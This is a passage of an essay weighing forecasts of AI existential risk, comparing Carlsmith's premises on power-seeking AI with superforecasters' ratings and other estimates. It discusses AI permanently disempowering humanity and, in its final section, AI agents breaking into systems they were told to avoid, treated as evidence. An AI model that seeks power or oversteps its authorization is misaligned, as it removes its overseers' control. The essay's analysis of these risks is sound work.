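People who worry about AI have been wrong as well. Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology and for AI surpassing humans passed without either happening. The more recent forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were more accurate. They came from 421 people, three-quarters of whom thought human-level AI had more than a 10 percent chance of ending extremely badly. The forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research, close to the actual 1.13, but they predicted 62 percent on professional cybersecurity tasks and the actual score was 82 percent. They also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it came to $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's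 most important problem, predicting 2 percent when about 0.6 percent did. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. Suppose a reader treats these scenarios as the only possibilities and, after a run of surprising test scores, raises the probability of the faster one from 20 to 50 percent. The reader's estimate of the risk then rises from 3.6 to 6 percent. That is a substantial increase, but even certainty about fast progress would raise the estimate only to 10 percent. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain,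 the reader would need arguments about what such an AI would do, and test scores provide little information about that.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Because Carlsmith split his estimate into six premises, readers can see where the sceptics disagree with him. His employer, Open Philanthropy, funded Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review his report and rate each premise. The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

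| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Failures cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, estimated overall | 5% | 1% |

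The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42 percent against 21 percent. For the last three, their combined probability was 0.5 percent and his was 25 percent. The disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous systems will cause an existential catastrophe once people have strong reasons to deploy them. Faster progress mostly affects the first premise, which the superforecasters already rated as more likely than Carlsmith did, so it can't explain much of the gap.

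The last row of the table is also odd, because multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but it could also come from using medians, without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, another gives 0.9 and 0.2, and a third gives 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each premise is 0.2, and the product of these medians is 0.04. But the forecasters' own products are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, with a median of 0.18.

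On a separate question, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070. If it does, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent. Together these imply at least a 2.4 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, which is higher again. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, but anyone who quotes "1 percent" as the superforecasters' view should mention this estimate too.

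Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-range questions indicates accuracy about 2070. He also considered the last premise partly a matter of ethics, because it concerns how bad a permanent loss of power would be. He still accepted that he had to move a little. Someone who would have become more worried if the superforecasters had given high numbers must become less worried when they give low ones, or their worry could only increase. How much less depends on how surprising the low numbers were, and he had probably expected them.

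Carlsmith remarked that superforecasters gave lower numbers even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant in the 2022 tournament objected in a comment, saying they thought most people in the tournament had not engaged that deeply. This objection doesn't apply directly to the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who had at least read it and answered it premise by premise.

### Early steps in other low estimates

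The 0.4 percent estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders has a deadline of 2043, so its ten steps can't be scored yet. Fast progress since 2023 is not a fair refutation, because they wrote that they expected "stunning advancements in AI over the next 20 years". Setting the probabilities of the first two steps (the algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people do) to 100 percent raises the product only to 1.7 percent.

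As with Silver's estimate of Trump, though, success at the early steps should also raise some of the later probabilities. A breakthrough in algorithms is stronger evidence about the cost of running an AI than about the chance of a war.

A sceptical commenter who estimated a 0.3 percent risk in 2010 expected progress to depend on building more hardware, while Yudkowsky in 2008 imagined a few programmers with modest computers. The commenter was closer to what happened on that point. The later stages of the estimate have not yet been scored.

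### Who takes the danger seriously

In 2010, XiXiDu could reasonably ask why so few people outside MIRI were raising the alarm. By late 2026, a critic can no longer assume that so few are. The panel that gives a 10 percent chance of mass death after fast progress includes prominent AI scientists and people from industry. Even the 2022 superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38 percent, gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against existential risks.

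Companies and governments have also acted. OpenAI's safety framework tracks catastrophic risks from its models, and according to Epoch AI, the company's rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers rose from medium to high in 2025. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel's median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. None of this proves that anyone involved believes AI could cause extinction, because a government can limit exports to keep an advantage over rivals, and a company can hold back a model because criminals might use it to break into computers.

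Wider concern about AI risk is weaker evidence if it spread from MIRI, and it is hard to tell how much did. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had learned about AI risk largely from MIRI and groups close to it. But people who already worry about extinction are also more likely to attend such meetups, so the figure doesn't show where the experts' concern came from.

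Shulman seems to have been right in 2013 that the wider AI community would take up the problem. This complicates the discounting argument, because it makes MIRI look less necessary but its cause more respectable.

### When AI systems exceed their authorization

Cases where an AI agent does something nobody authorized are the most direct evidence about Carlsmith's later premises. If an agent gets into computers it was told to leave alone, it had the ability to do so, and its training and safeguards failed to stop it. Such a case doesn't show that the agent could have kept its access once people noticed, or that it had lasting goals of its own, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish an assigned task may stop when the task is done.

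Such a case should change a reader's credence only to the extent that the two sides gave it different probabilities. Suppose people who think the danger is real gave a 95 percent chance to seeing a breach of this kind by now, and people who think it isn't gave 80 percent, since software often misbehaves. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a 5 percent credence that the danger is real rises to 5.9 percent. If the sceptics had instead given it 10 percent, the credence would rise to 33 percent. A sceptic who wants to treat a breach as ordinary should therefore be able to show that they expected it.

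The panel's forecasts suggest that many people expect serious accidents but no catastrophe. The median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent. Yet even if AI progresses fast, the median expert gives only a 5 percent chance that it will kill over a tenth of humanity by then. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into imposing protections in time. On that view, an early, visible failure could lower the remaining risk, provided people respond to it.
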